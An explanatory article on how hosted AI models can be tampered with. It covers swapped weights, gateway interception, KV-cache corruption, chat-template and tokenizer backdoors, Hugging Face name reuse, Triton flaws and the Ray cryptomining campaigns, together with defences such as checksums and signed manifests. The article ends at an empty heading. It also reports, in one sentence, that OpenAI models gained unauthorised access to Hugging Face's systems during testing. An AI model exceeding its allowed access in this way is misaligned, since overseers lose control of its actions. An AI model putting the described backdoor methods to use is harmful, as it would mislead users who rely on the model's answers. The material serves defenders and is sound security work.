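# Tampering with hosted AI models: swapped weights and intercepted inference traffic

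## How a hosted model is served and where it can be altered

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its users neither own nor see, usually rented servers in a cloud provider's data centre. Users send it text over a network and get text back. Most chatbots and coding assistants work this way because large models need graphics processing units (GPUs), expensive chips that few customers want to buy and run themselves.

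The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A small model has several billion weights. Anyone who can change the weights, the software around them, or the messages going in and out can change the model's answers. Tampering means doing so without the knowledge of the people who rely on those answers.

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, lists model manipulation among six common ways of attacking an AI system. RAND's page on the subject, *Model Manipulation*, covers attackers who alter, replace or steal a trained model. The malicious part may be in the weights, the architecture, the configuration or the environment in which the model runs. RAND lists four ways in: compromised components from suppliers, insiders, unauthorised access (through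 stolen passwords, misconfiguration or weak isolation), and interference while somebody builds or packages the model. It rates the difficulty "moderate" and the consequence "high". On the scale in RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), a moderate attack takes technical expertise and some knowledge of the model, and a high consequence can mean persistent misuse or a compromised system. The single difficulty rating covers attacks that require very different skills and access, such as putting a bad file in a public repository and changing numbers in the memory of a running GPU.

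### The path of a request

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot, and a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. (Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding, so it is not safe without a doctor's advice.) The hospital's software receives the question first. It adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the hospital, and everything the patient and the chatbot have written so far. The software has to send this history every time because a language model keeps no state between requests, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *SMetric*, a study of how large providers distribute their traffic.

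The request may then go to a gateway, a service between the customer and the model provider that forwards requests and responses. Examples include OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey (Wang and Tian, 2026, *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*). Customers use a gateway to reach many providers' models through one connection. The gateway selects the provider and model for each request and determines what happens if the first choice fails.

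At the provider, a router sends each question to one of many model instances. Wang and colleagues define an instance as one or more GPUs that together hold a full copy of the weights, and the two clusters they studied each contained thousands of accelerator chips. If an intruder has altered one instance out of a hundred, most of a defender's test questions will reach a clean one. A patient may still get the altered copy repeatedly, because routers often send follow-up questions to the instance that handled the earlier ones.

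The chosen machine, called the host, runs an inference server, the program that loads the model, receives requests and returns answers. The server arranges the messages in the format the model expects, called a chat template, and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) describes the two phases that follow. In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it adds one token per step. Because every step reads the weights again, a change to the weights in memory can affect the next token.

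Both phases use the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the server doesn't have to compute them again. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, Anwar and Keshvadi put the cache at 128 kibibytes per token, or 512 mebibytes for a prompt of 4,096 tokens, on a GPU where the weights already take up about 16 of 24 gigabytes. Servers also keep cache entries after a request ends, because the next request may begin with the same text. The hospital's system prompt is identical for every patient, so the server can process it once and reuse the result. Shared system prompts accounted for 18 to 20 percent of all cache reuse in the traffic that Wang and colleagues recorded from coding agents. When GPU memory fills up, the server moves entries to the host's ordinary memory and then to cloud storage, and loads them back when a request needs them. Some providers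 run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the cache over the network between them. The cache therefore passes through many places where the patient's words never appear as text.

### Where the encryption ends

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, protects each leg of this trip. It hides the text from anyone listening on the line and lets the receiving machine detect any change made on the way. But TLS protects the text only between two machines, and the text is unencrypted at both ends. The patient's question crosses at least three such connections: phone to hospital, hospital to gateway, and gateway to provider. The gateway decrypts the request, reads it and encrypts it again for the next leg.

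Wang and Tian explain that the customer's TLS connection usually ends at the gateway, so its operator sees prompts, answers, credentials and tool calls (a model's instructions to other software). They add that the operator could pass the request to a cheaper model, alter the answer or invent the usage figures, and still return a normal-looking response. If the gateway changed "not safe" to "safe", the hospital's software would receive a properly encrypted message from the machine it had meant to contact, with no warning. The gateway's logs would be poor evidence, because the same operator writes them.

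Someone who controls only a cable or network switch between the two ends of the connection can do much less. They can block or delay the encrypted traffic, but to rewrite it they must first become one of the ends, for instance by tricking the hospital's software into connecting to their machine.

### The path of the model file

The weights reach the GPU by another route, usually long before the patient asks anything. A publisher uploads a model file, which stores the weights, to a repository such as the public site Hugging Face. The company that will run the model downloads the file to its own cloud storage, then copies it to the host's disk. When the inference server starts, it loads the file into memory and then onto the GPU. Companies that keep their weights secret use a private version of the same route.

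Anwar and Keshvadi kept their model on a 60-gigabyte disk volume, and a restarted server reloaded the weights from that disk instead of the remote registry. This saves time, but it also determines how long tampering lasts. A tampered copy on the disk survives every restart, even if the registry's copy is clean. A change made only to the weights in memory disappears at the next restart unless whatever made the change runs again. The best evidence disappears with it, so an operator who restarts a misbehaving server before investigating may find nothing.

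Operators also download the inference server, commonly as a container image, which packages the program with the libraries it needs. They can request the image by a tag, such as a version number, or by a digest, a value computed from the image's contents. A publisher, or an intruder with the publisher's password, can move a tag to a different image, but nobody can reassign a digest. Anwar and Keshvadi recorded the digests of the images they ran.

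### What a checksum covers

A digest of this kind is a checksum, also called a hash: a short value computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Take a toy model with four weights: 3, 7, 2 and 5. A toy checksum multiplies each number by its position and adds up the results:

3×1 + 7×2 + 2×3 + 5×4 = 43

The publisher posts the number 43, and everyone who downloads the file repeats the sum. If someone changes the 7 to an 8 along the way, the sum comes to 45 and the file fails the check.

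This toy checksum is easy to fool, since the weights 5, 6, 2 and 5 also give 43. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash and is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the host's main processor computes the hash of the weights and compares it with a reference value from the publisher or a signing authority. The reference value must come from somewhere the intruder does not control, because an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash published with it. Publishers therefore also use signatures, which cryptographically tie a hash to the holder of a particular key.

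Suppose the hospital's server checks the four weights at nine in the morning, gets 43, and loads them. At ten an intruder changes the 7 to an 8 in the GPU's memory. The file on disk still gives 43 at eleven and again a week later. The copy in memory, which answers patients, would give 45, but nobody runs the check on it. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It can last for weeks if a server loads a model once and keeps it running.

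The gap stays open partly because hashing a large model is slow. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes, and a model of nearly a terabyte more than ten minutes. Operators are therefore tempted to store the result of one check and rely on it, although it is no longer valid once somebody alters the weights. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU itself. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding small keyed checks inside the weights, the KV cache and other working data, so that the chip can verify them as it reads. In tests of the circuit design on a model of half a billion weights, the checks added 0.41 percent to the time for reading all the weights. SILK needs new circuitry, so operators cannot use it on today's servers.

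A check can also miss tampering because it covers only part of the model. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and alters the computational graph, which specifies the model's operations and their order. A checksum of the weights would still match, so the checksum must include the graph to detect the change. *BadEngram* (2026) presents a more complete verifier, which compares every part of a model with a signed list before loading. In a test on a full-size model, it rejected the altered copy and flagged exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed. The paper states that the verifier does not catch a file that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, a compromised signing system, or any change after the check.

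### The tampering points

The table lists the places on the two paths where an intruder could change what the patient reads and, for each one, the result a fresh checksum of the model file on the host's disk would give.

| Where | What the intruder changes | Checksum of the file on disk | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's repository | The file that every operator downloads | Fails, if the reference value comes from a source the intruder does not control | Until the publisher corrects the file and operators download it again |
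| Cloud storage or host's disk | The file that one operator loads | Fails | Through restarts, until someone replaces the file |
| Server settings, chat template, system prompt | The instructions around the question | Passes, unless the check includes the settings | Until someone restores the settings |
| Loaded weights | The working copy in memory | Passes | Until the server reloads the file |
| KV cache | The intermediate results of a conversation | Passes | Until the server discards the entries |
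| Request or response in transit | The text itself | Passes | One message at a time |

Server settings are easy to overlook because they seem routine. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers at Oasis Security altered the chat template on a model server behind NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in isolation. Without touching the agent itself, they inserted instructions that persisted across later conversations and stayed active even when the agent supplied a different system prompt. Anwar and Keshvadi took each setting from what the server reported at start-up, not from what they had requested. They did this to keep their benchmarks accurate, but it would also help a defender detect altered settings. An intruder with full control of the server could still falsify the report.

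Researchers have already demonstrated tampering with loaded weights in the laboratory. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) asked a small model the same question twice and got answers with different meanings, although the file on disk had not changed. They work for Stealthium, which sells software to detect such changes. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) reports a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security firm Eclypsium in which compromised infrastructure affected a model in a way traditional security tools could not detect.

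The KV cache is the least familiar target. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) considers an attacker who cannot change the prompt or the weights but can alter cached values, for example through a compromised server program or a badly configured shared one. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) found that replacing blocks of the cache could steer an ongoing conversation to a topic the attacker chose. The patient's screen and the hospital's log would both show the right question, but the model would continue from a different history. Attackers can also exploit cache reuse between customers. Some newer systems reuse cache entries for a passage wherever it appears in a prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HijackKV* that these entries can carry the influence of text that preceded the passage in an attacker's earlier request, even if that text does not appear in the victim's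 input.

### Who controls what

An outsider attacks over the network by exploiting a software flaw. In the NemoClaw case, the model server accepted commands without authentication, a flaw NVIDIA rated 8.1 out of 10. Depending on the flaw, an outsider can gain control of anything from a single setting to the whole host.

An attacker who is another customer on the same hardware has a legitimate account but must get past the isolation between tenants. *BlockJack* (2026) describes one way to do this, using a hardware fault to change the table that records which cache blocks belong to which request. The victim's request then reads cached state from the attacker's request. A gateway operator has no access to the provider's weights, but has the text of every message in both directions without exploiting any flaw.

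Employees can tamper with a model using access they already have. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, includes the threat of an insider at a cloud provider or developer changing configuration files, parameters or the model itself, and warns that the insider may go undetected without proper logging. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank nation-states as the most likely attackers on frontier models and insiders as moderately likely, and note that the two can overlap because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. They are particularly concerned about senior executives, who can often override security controls.

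The cloud provider controls the hosts, the storage and the internal network, and researchers disagree about how far to trust it. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) makes the common assumption that a provider is "honest-but-curious": it may read customers' data, but it will run the service faithfully, since any detected tampering would destroy their trust. That is plausible for a large company as a whole but much less so for an obscure reseller or a single disgruntled engineer, and the deterrent works only if somebody notices the tampering. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) allows for a dishonest provider, which might save money by running a cheaper model than it promised or by returning stored answers without running the model. Spoczynski and Melara do not trust the host's operating system, the storage, the network or neighbouring virtual machines. They rely on protected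 hardware and on attestation, in which that hardware signs a record of which software started on it.

### Theft and tampering

RAND's definition covers both stealing a model and altering it. Banerjee and Aarne separate the two using the traditional division in computer security, in which theft is a loss of confidentiality and tampering is a loss of integrity. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) focuses on theft, which would give an attacker an AI company's "crown jewels". Theft harms the owner first. The thief may misuse the copy elsewhere, but the hospital's chatbot still gives correct answers. After tampering, the owner still has the model, but the patient gets bad advice about ibuprofen and cannot inspect the machine that produced it.

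*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls an inference server and smuggles the weights out, hidden in ordinary responses. The same attacker could also change the responses. Although theft and tampering can start from the same access, the defences against them overlap less. Encryption and limits on outgoing traffic help against theft, because a thief needs only to read the weights but must then send out a great deal of data. Someone who alters a few numbers in memory needs write access and sends nothing out.

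Much current guidance focuses more on theft than on tampering. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists model theft or model stealing among the threats for all six of its controls for the weights of deployed models, but mentions tampering only in some of the explanations. The guide's overview is more balanced, calling for integrity checks in all four phases of a system's life, from design to operation, and for runtime monitoring in the last two.

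Banerjee and Aarne expect financially motivated criminals to prefer theft or ransomware, because altering a model takes skill and pays little. This seems right for the weights of a frontier model, but it doesn't apply to a gateway that charges for an expensive model and serves a cheap one, where the profit is immediate and no special skill is needed. They also give direct edits to weights a low priority, because developers would notice crude damage at once when comparing a model with the checkpoints saved during training. That comparison would miss a narrow edit to one running copy, such as Stojaczyk and Tinoco's, because the edit leaves the saved checkpoints and the file on disk unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend checksums and signed checkpoints,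 which are well suited to stopping this attack as long as the attacker replaces the file.

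## Model names taken over on hosting platforms, and signed model files

The most direct way to change a hosted model's answers is to get its operator to load a different file. Operators usually fetch a public model by name. On Hugging Face, this name consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. A program can download the latest version using only this name.

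Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name. The new owner can then create a model with the same name as the old one, and every program that still loads the model by that name receives the new owner's file. Unit 42 calls this model namespace reuse.

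A name of this kind only identifies where a model is hosted. Hugging Face prevents two accounts from holding the same name at the same time, but a name can later pass to different people.

What an operator notices depends on how the original owner left. If the owner simply deleted the account, downloads fail with a "not found" error until somebody else takes the name, so the operator at least has an outage to investigate. If the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting their own, for example after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and downloads keep working. If a stranger later registers the abandoned name, the redirect stops and the stranger's model takes its place without any interruption. The warning sign appears while the redirect still works, when the old name leads to a different author and the old author's account no longer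 exists.

Companies that never dealt with Hugging Face directly were also exposed, because cloud providers offer its models in their own catalogues. Unit 42 found reusable names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for building and running models. Vertex AI still marked some of these models as verified, which meant only that Google had confirmed they could run there. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server, and deployed it from the catalogue. On Vertex AI they got into the container running the model, which had limited access within Google's cloud. On Azure they gained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests, which gave them initial access to the customer's environment. The researchers removed the code afterwards.

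Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed vulnerable models. Thousands of open-source projects referred to model names that anyone could claim, sometimes in places that developers rarely review, such as default settings.

An attacker does not need control of the machine to change a model's answers. A replacement model that gave bad advice about ibuprofen but contained no suspicious code would have arrived by the same route, and a malware scanner would have had little to find.

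Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. If the scan looks only for missing authors, it could miss a name that someone re-registered since the previous scan. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes no fix by either company and considers the risk still present.

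The same weakness affects Hugging Face apps that other websites embed. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deletions of such apps over 30 days in the spring of 2025. It identified nine websites that still embedded a deleted app, which an attacker could replace by registering a conflicting name. The paper treats nine as a lower bound because of limits in the measurement.

### Two flaws in Vertex AI

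A malicious model can also endanger other models hosted alongside it. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in Vertex AI that Google has since fixed.

The first concerned custom jobs, in which customers run their own code to tune a model. These jobs ran under a Google-managed account with far more permissions than the jobs needed. Someone allowed only to create such jobs could read and export data from across the customer's project. Unit 42 demonstrated reading, but the account could also write to and delete every storage bucket in the project. Customers often keep model files there, so an attacker could probably have replaced a model file. Verifying the file's checksum at loading time would have caught the replacement.

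An attacker could exploit the second flaw through a poisoned model that a data scientist might import from a public repository. When the researchers deployed one in a test project, they gained an account that could download every other model there. They could also copy the adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model, even though Google had disabled the export button for those models. The account had read-only access, and the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete anything in the cluster failed, so the flaw allowed theft but not tampering. The other models' files would still have passed every checksum, so an operator would have had to look for the copying in access logs.

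OpenAI (2026) confirmed that in July 2026 its models gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's production systems while being tested for hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether hosted models had changed.

### Pinning an exact version

The easiest defence against a reused name is to identify a model by more than its name. Unit 42 advises operators to pin a model, which means requesting a specific commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. Like the digest of a container image, the identifier depends on the contents, so a stranger who takes over the name cannot give a different model the same identifier. If the stranger has replaced the model, the download fails and the operator learns that something is wrong.

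Even with a pinned commit, an operator relies on the hub to return the correct files. To avoid this, the operator can record a checksum of the files and check it against each download. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then copying it to storage the operator controls, which also protects against outages.

Most models are folders of files, so it is not obvious what to checksum. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) proposes listing the files with a checksum for each and pinning the checksum of the list. A change to any file changes its entry, and therefore the checksum of the list.

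Pinning works well for a version the operator has already examined. It doesn't help the operator decide whether a later version is genuine, because they must get a new checksum from somewhere.

### Signing the whole set

A signature solves this problem by letting the operator check each new version against the same publisher identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher signs a manifest, a single list with a checksum for every file. The signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change the model's own format.

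*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signature on a manifest is better than a separate signature on each file. With separate signatures, operators must fetch and check many of them, and the files can end up mismatched. For instance, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and each file would still have a valid signature. A manifest also lets a computer calculate the checksums in parallel and lets operators check only the files they use.

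Publishers can sign with a long-lived private key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious models until somebody notices. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes an alternative in which the publisher's training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the certificate and the signature in a public transparency log, so anyone can confirm that the signature is in the log even after the certificate has expired.

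The log is mainly a defence against insiders. A rogue employee with access to the signing system could produce a valid signature for a tampered model, but the log would contain an entry that the company did not expect. The company must monitor the log to catch this, because an operator who only checks that an entry exists would accept the tampered model.

### Checking before loading

CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before the server loads it from disk into memory. The verifier first checks that the signer is on the operator's list of trusted identities and that the signature on the manifest is valid. It then recomputes each file's checksum, and the model passes only if all of them match the manifest.

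How much time hashing adds depends heavily on when the computer does it. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading a 140-gigabyte model took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 percent, because the processor could hash faster than the disk and network could deliver. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to about 57 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. A server that has to download the model anyway can therefore avoid most of the delay that tempts operators to skip the check.

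*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks the signatures of models already on disk, using the GPU as the weights are loaded onto it. This was up to 269 times faster than the paper's CPU baseline. Gan and Ghodsi want operators to check models before every use, and cite a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's internal models.

The software must also refuse to start the model when the check cannot run. Kliukovkin argues that a missing signature or a crashed verifier should block the launch just as a wrong checksum does, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature as easily as replace the weights. A mode that only warns can help during a migration, but it still lets a tampered model start.

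### What the manifest must cover

Weights are the largest part of a model, but several small files beside them can change its answers just as much.

Chat templates are the best-studied example. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the template so that it added hidden instructions when the user's message contained a particular phrase. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent on average when the phrase was present, and did not measurably change when it was absent. The altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans. The researchers used GGUF, a popular format that stores the template and the weights in one file. A checksum of the whole file would reveal the change, which a checksum of the weights alone would miss.

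The tokenizer, which translates between text and the numbers a model works with, is equally vulnerable to tampering. The security company HiddenLayer changed the text attached to a single token in the tokenizer file of Microsoft's Phi-4. The model still made the same predictions, but the web addresses it wrote now led through a server the attacker chose.

According to *CVE-2026-7669*, an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a flaw in the inference server SGLang allowed a tokenizer configuration file to make the server run code from the model's repository. The code ran even if the operator had disabled such code, and the server did not log it.

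Adapters need a signature too, because operators often get them from someone other than the publisher of the base model. An unsigned adapter can change the model's answers even when the base model passes every check.

Even the weights may fall outside the signature. Many people run a quantized model, a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits, often made by someone other than the original publisher. The copy's checksum differs from the original's, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but that proves only who made it, not that it is free of tampering. An independent party could repeat the compression and compare the results if the person who made the copy had recorded how they did it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face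 and found none with a complete enough record.

The outlook is better than that figure suggests. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on standard Intel-type processors after supplying the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe. For recent models, at least, publishers could close much of this gap by recording a few more settings.

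### One swapped file in five

Suppose the hospital's chatbot uses a model made up of five files, and the publisher has signed a manifest of all five. An intruder gets into the hospital's cloud storage and replaces the chat template with one that tells the model to play down drug interactions. The next time the server starts, the verifier finds a valid signature from the expected publisher and recomputes the five checksums. (The values below are invented and much shorter than real ones.)

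| File | Checksum in the signed manifest | Checksum of the file on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | a41f | a41f | Match |
| Adapter | 09c2 | 09c2 | Match |
| Tokenizer | 7be0 | 7be0 | Match |
| Chat template | d358 | 52b9 | Mismatch |
| Configuration | 61aa | 61aa | Match |

The verifier rejects the whole model and reports that the chat template caused the failure. The check doesn't show what the new template does, so staff should keep a copy for investigation before restoring the original. If the publisher had signed only the weights, the model would have passed verification and the chatbot would have started giving dangerous advice.

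The intruder might try to hide the change by writing 52b9 into the manifest. All five checksums would then be correct, but the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the intruder signed the new manifest with their own key, the signature would be valid but from the wrong person, and the verifier would reject it as long as the hospital had specified whose signature to accept.

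An attacker is more likely to succeed by replacing all five files with an older version that the publisher signed. Every checksum matches and the signer is correct, but the older version may have a fault that the publisher has since fixed. Kliukovkin recommends that operators specify the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version. A pinned checksum would also stop this substitution, which is a good reason to use pinning and signing together.

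### Adoption in 2026

Publishers have made more progress than operators. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the signing format. The main software for creating and checking these signatures is free, but the package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025) still labels it "alpha", meaning early software that may change.

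Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that enforcement during download was still manual in KServe, a widely used system for running models on the cluster manager Kubernetes. Kubernetes can reject an unsigned container image before a program starts, but KServe typically downloads the weights from cloud storage after that check, so the check doesn't cover them. Operators can avoid this by packaging the model as a container image, but most don't. Red Hat ships an add-on that verifies signed models in the workloads an administrator selects, but it cannot pin checksums. Kliukovkin has proposed building signature verification and checksum pinning into KServe's own downloader, and the project's community was still reviewing the proposal.

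### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature doesn't verify the quality of the files, so a model that somebody poisoned or altered before signing still passes the signature check. CoSAI notes that publishers can add signed statements, such as test scores or a description of the training data, but the operator still has to trust that those statements are true. Repeating the compression, as Liu and Tsai did, has the same limit, because if malicious weights were compressed as claimed, the result will match exactly.

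A hospital's patients cannot tell from a published signature whether the server checked it. The server might have skipped the check, run it in warning mode, or verified one folder and loaded another. Even a server that checks may do so less often than its operator assumes. In KServe, the downloader runs once, when the serving environment first starts. If only the model server restarts later, it loads the files already on disk without a new check, even though another program in the same environment may have changed them since the download.

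Gan and Ghodsi narrow this gap with a system that checks the weights as they enter the GPU. They assume that any tampering has happened by then, and the system would miss a later change to the loaded weights.

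## Takeover of inference servers and clusters: NVIDIA Triton and Ray

A signature check usually runs on the same host as the model, so an intruder who controls the host can let the check pass and then change what the server does. Two cases from 2025 show how an intruder might gain that control. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a way to take over NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server and reported it to NVIDIA. Criminals took over clusters running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, and used them to make money.

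### Three flaws in Triton

Triton is open-source software for running models at scale. It handles models from all the major AI frameworks by passing each one to a backend, a component that can run that type of model. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* concerns the Python backend, which runs models written directly in Python. Several other backends depend on it, so an operator could be running it without having chosen to.

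The Python backend consists of two programs, one that receives requests and one that loads and runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, a region of the host's memory that both can open by name. Nobody outside the server is supposed to know the name, but Wiz found that when a certain kind of request failed, the error message returned to the sender included it in full.

The leaked name was useful to an attacker because Triton lets customers pass data through shared memory. To avoid sending large inputs over the network, a customer can set up a shared memory region and give Triton its name. Triton then reads inputs from that region and writes outputs to it. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the customer, so an attacker who supplied the leaked name could make the server read and write its own private memory.

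That memory also held the control data that the two programs use to coordinate. Wiz concluded that an attacker could corrupt this data and then run their own code, which would give them full control of the server. Wiz has not published the details of that last step.

NVIDIA listed the flaws under the public identifiers CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. An attacker needed no password, and the requests that reached the private memory were valid uses of a documented feature. In the server's logs, the start of a break-in might look like one failed request followed by ordinary ones.

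Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes on 4 August, 81 days later. Operators have to update both the server and the Python backend to version 25.07. The update fixes the flaws but doesn't remove an intruder who has already exploited them.

### What control of the server allows

Wiz warns that an attacker could steal models, intercept users' data, manipulate answers or move on to other systems. An attacker could manipulate answers in several ways, which leave different evidence.

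The crudest way to tamper with a hosted model is to overwrite its file and make the server reload it. Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage* found that ONNX, a format for storing models, has no built-in check of integrity or authenticity, so nothing in the format reveals edits to the stored weights or the model's structure. A checksum from a trusted source would still expose the change.

An intruder can also load another model under the same name. Customers request a model by name, and the server's settings determine which folder the name refers to. If the intruder puts a different model in a new folder and points the name there, customers' software keeps working and the original files stay intact. A checksum of the original folder would still match, so to detect the swap, a defender has to check the files that the server actually loaded.

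An intruder running code on the server could change answers without a second model, because the server has each finished answer in readable form before sending it. The intruder could reverse the hospital chatbot's advice, as a dishonest gateway could, or add an instruction to the patient's question before the model receives it. Neither change would alter the loaded weights. The intruder could also edit those weights directly, which takes more skill. Of all these methods, only overwriting alters the original model file.

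### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray's users submit a program, called a job, and Ray finds machines in the cluster to run it. The interface for submitting jobs did not require a password, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run any program on the cluster.

This behaviour is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers at the company Anyscale dispute that it is a flaw. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), from the security company Oligo, they say that Ray is not intended for use outside a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that operators must provide security and isolation themselves. The US government's National Vulnerability Database and Google's equivalent still list the behaviour as a vulnerability.

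Ray is designed to run the programs people submit, so Anyscale's position is reasonable on a closed network. However, many operators connect Ray to the internet. They have no patched version to install, because the maintainers never changed the behaviour directly. A security scanner can find the problem, but the operator has to fix it by changing the network.

Oligo described the first campaign, ShadowRay, in March 2024. Attackers had been exploiting the flaw since late 2023 and had compromised thousands of exposed servers. They mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data from live AI systems.

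In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a second campaign by a different group, which called itself IronErn440. The campaign may have started as early as September 2024. The group sent test jobs to find clusters that would run them, then submitted malicious ones. It used Ray's scheduler to start its programs on every machine in a cluster, so it needed no further flaw to spread. Comments left in the code suggest that the attackers used a language model to write the programs.

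Compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. GitLab removed the account on 5 November. By 10 November the group had moved to GitHub, a similar site. It lost its code repository there on 17 November and created another the same day.

The group mainly wanted computing power. It looked for clusters with NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, which cost three to four dollars an hour to rent. Wiz reports that the group also took database passwords, cloud credentials, source code, proprietary AI models and datasets. It used some clusters to flood other targets with traffic and to search for more Ray servers.

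To avoid attention, the attackers limited their load to about 60 percent of a machine's processors, which left enough capacity for the owner's work to continue. They gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes and sent their mining traffic over the kind of encrypted connection that websites use. They also hid their GPU use from Ray. In one case, a program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity.

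Other signs were easier to spot. Several gangs competed for the same machines, killing each other's miners and sometimes the owner's work, and some clusters ran at 99 percent of processor capacity. Ray's job history recorded the commands and the resulting error messages, which the attackers used to correct their programs. An operator who checked that history would have seen jobs that nobody in the company had submitted.

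Someone who can run any program on every machine in a cluster can also replace the models the cluster serves. Wiz's summary lists stolen models but no altered ones.

### How many servers are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. They had seen only a few thousand at the time of the first campaign.

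An exposed server is one that accepts connections from anyone on the internet. It may still require a password, or show a status page but reject jobs. Some of the servers counted are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe only "a portion" as confirmed to be vulnerable or already compromised, so an attacker may be able to take over far fewer than 200,000 clusters.

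Counts of other AI servers have the same weakness. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that the security company SentinelOne found 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2 percent had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires visitors to log in before reaching the service, though some of the others may check for a key in another way. The surveys count different things and probably overlap, so adding their figures would be a mistake.

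insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* describes 25,000 Ollama servers that let strangers manage the models as well as query them. A visitor could delete models, download others onto the server, or create new ones with a system prompt of their choice. These servers have no password, and their operators exposed them by changing a single setting. As with Ray, people disagree about whether this open access is a flaw. Ollama's developers designed the interface this way, while the security company Tenable rates unauthenticated access to it 10, the maximum severity score.

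### Stolen credentials and hijacked models in 2026

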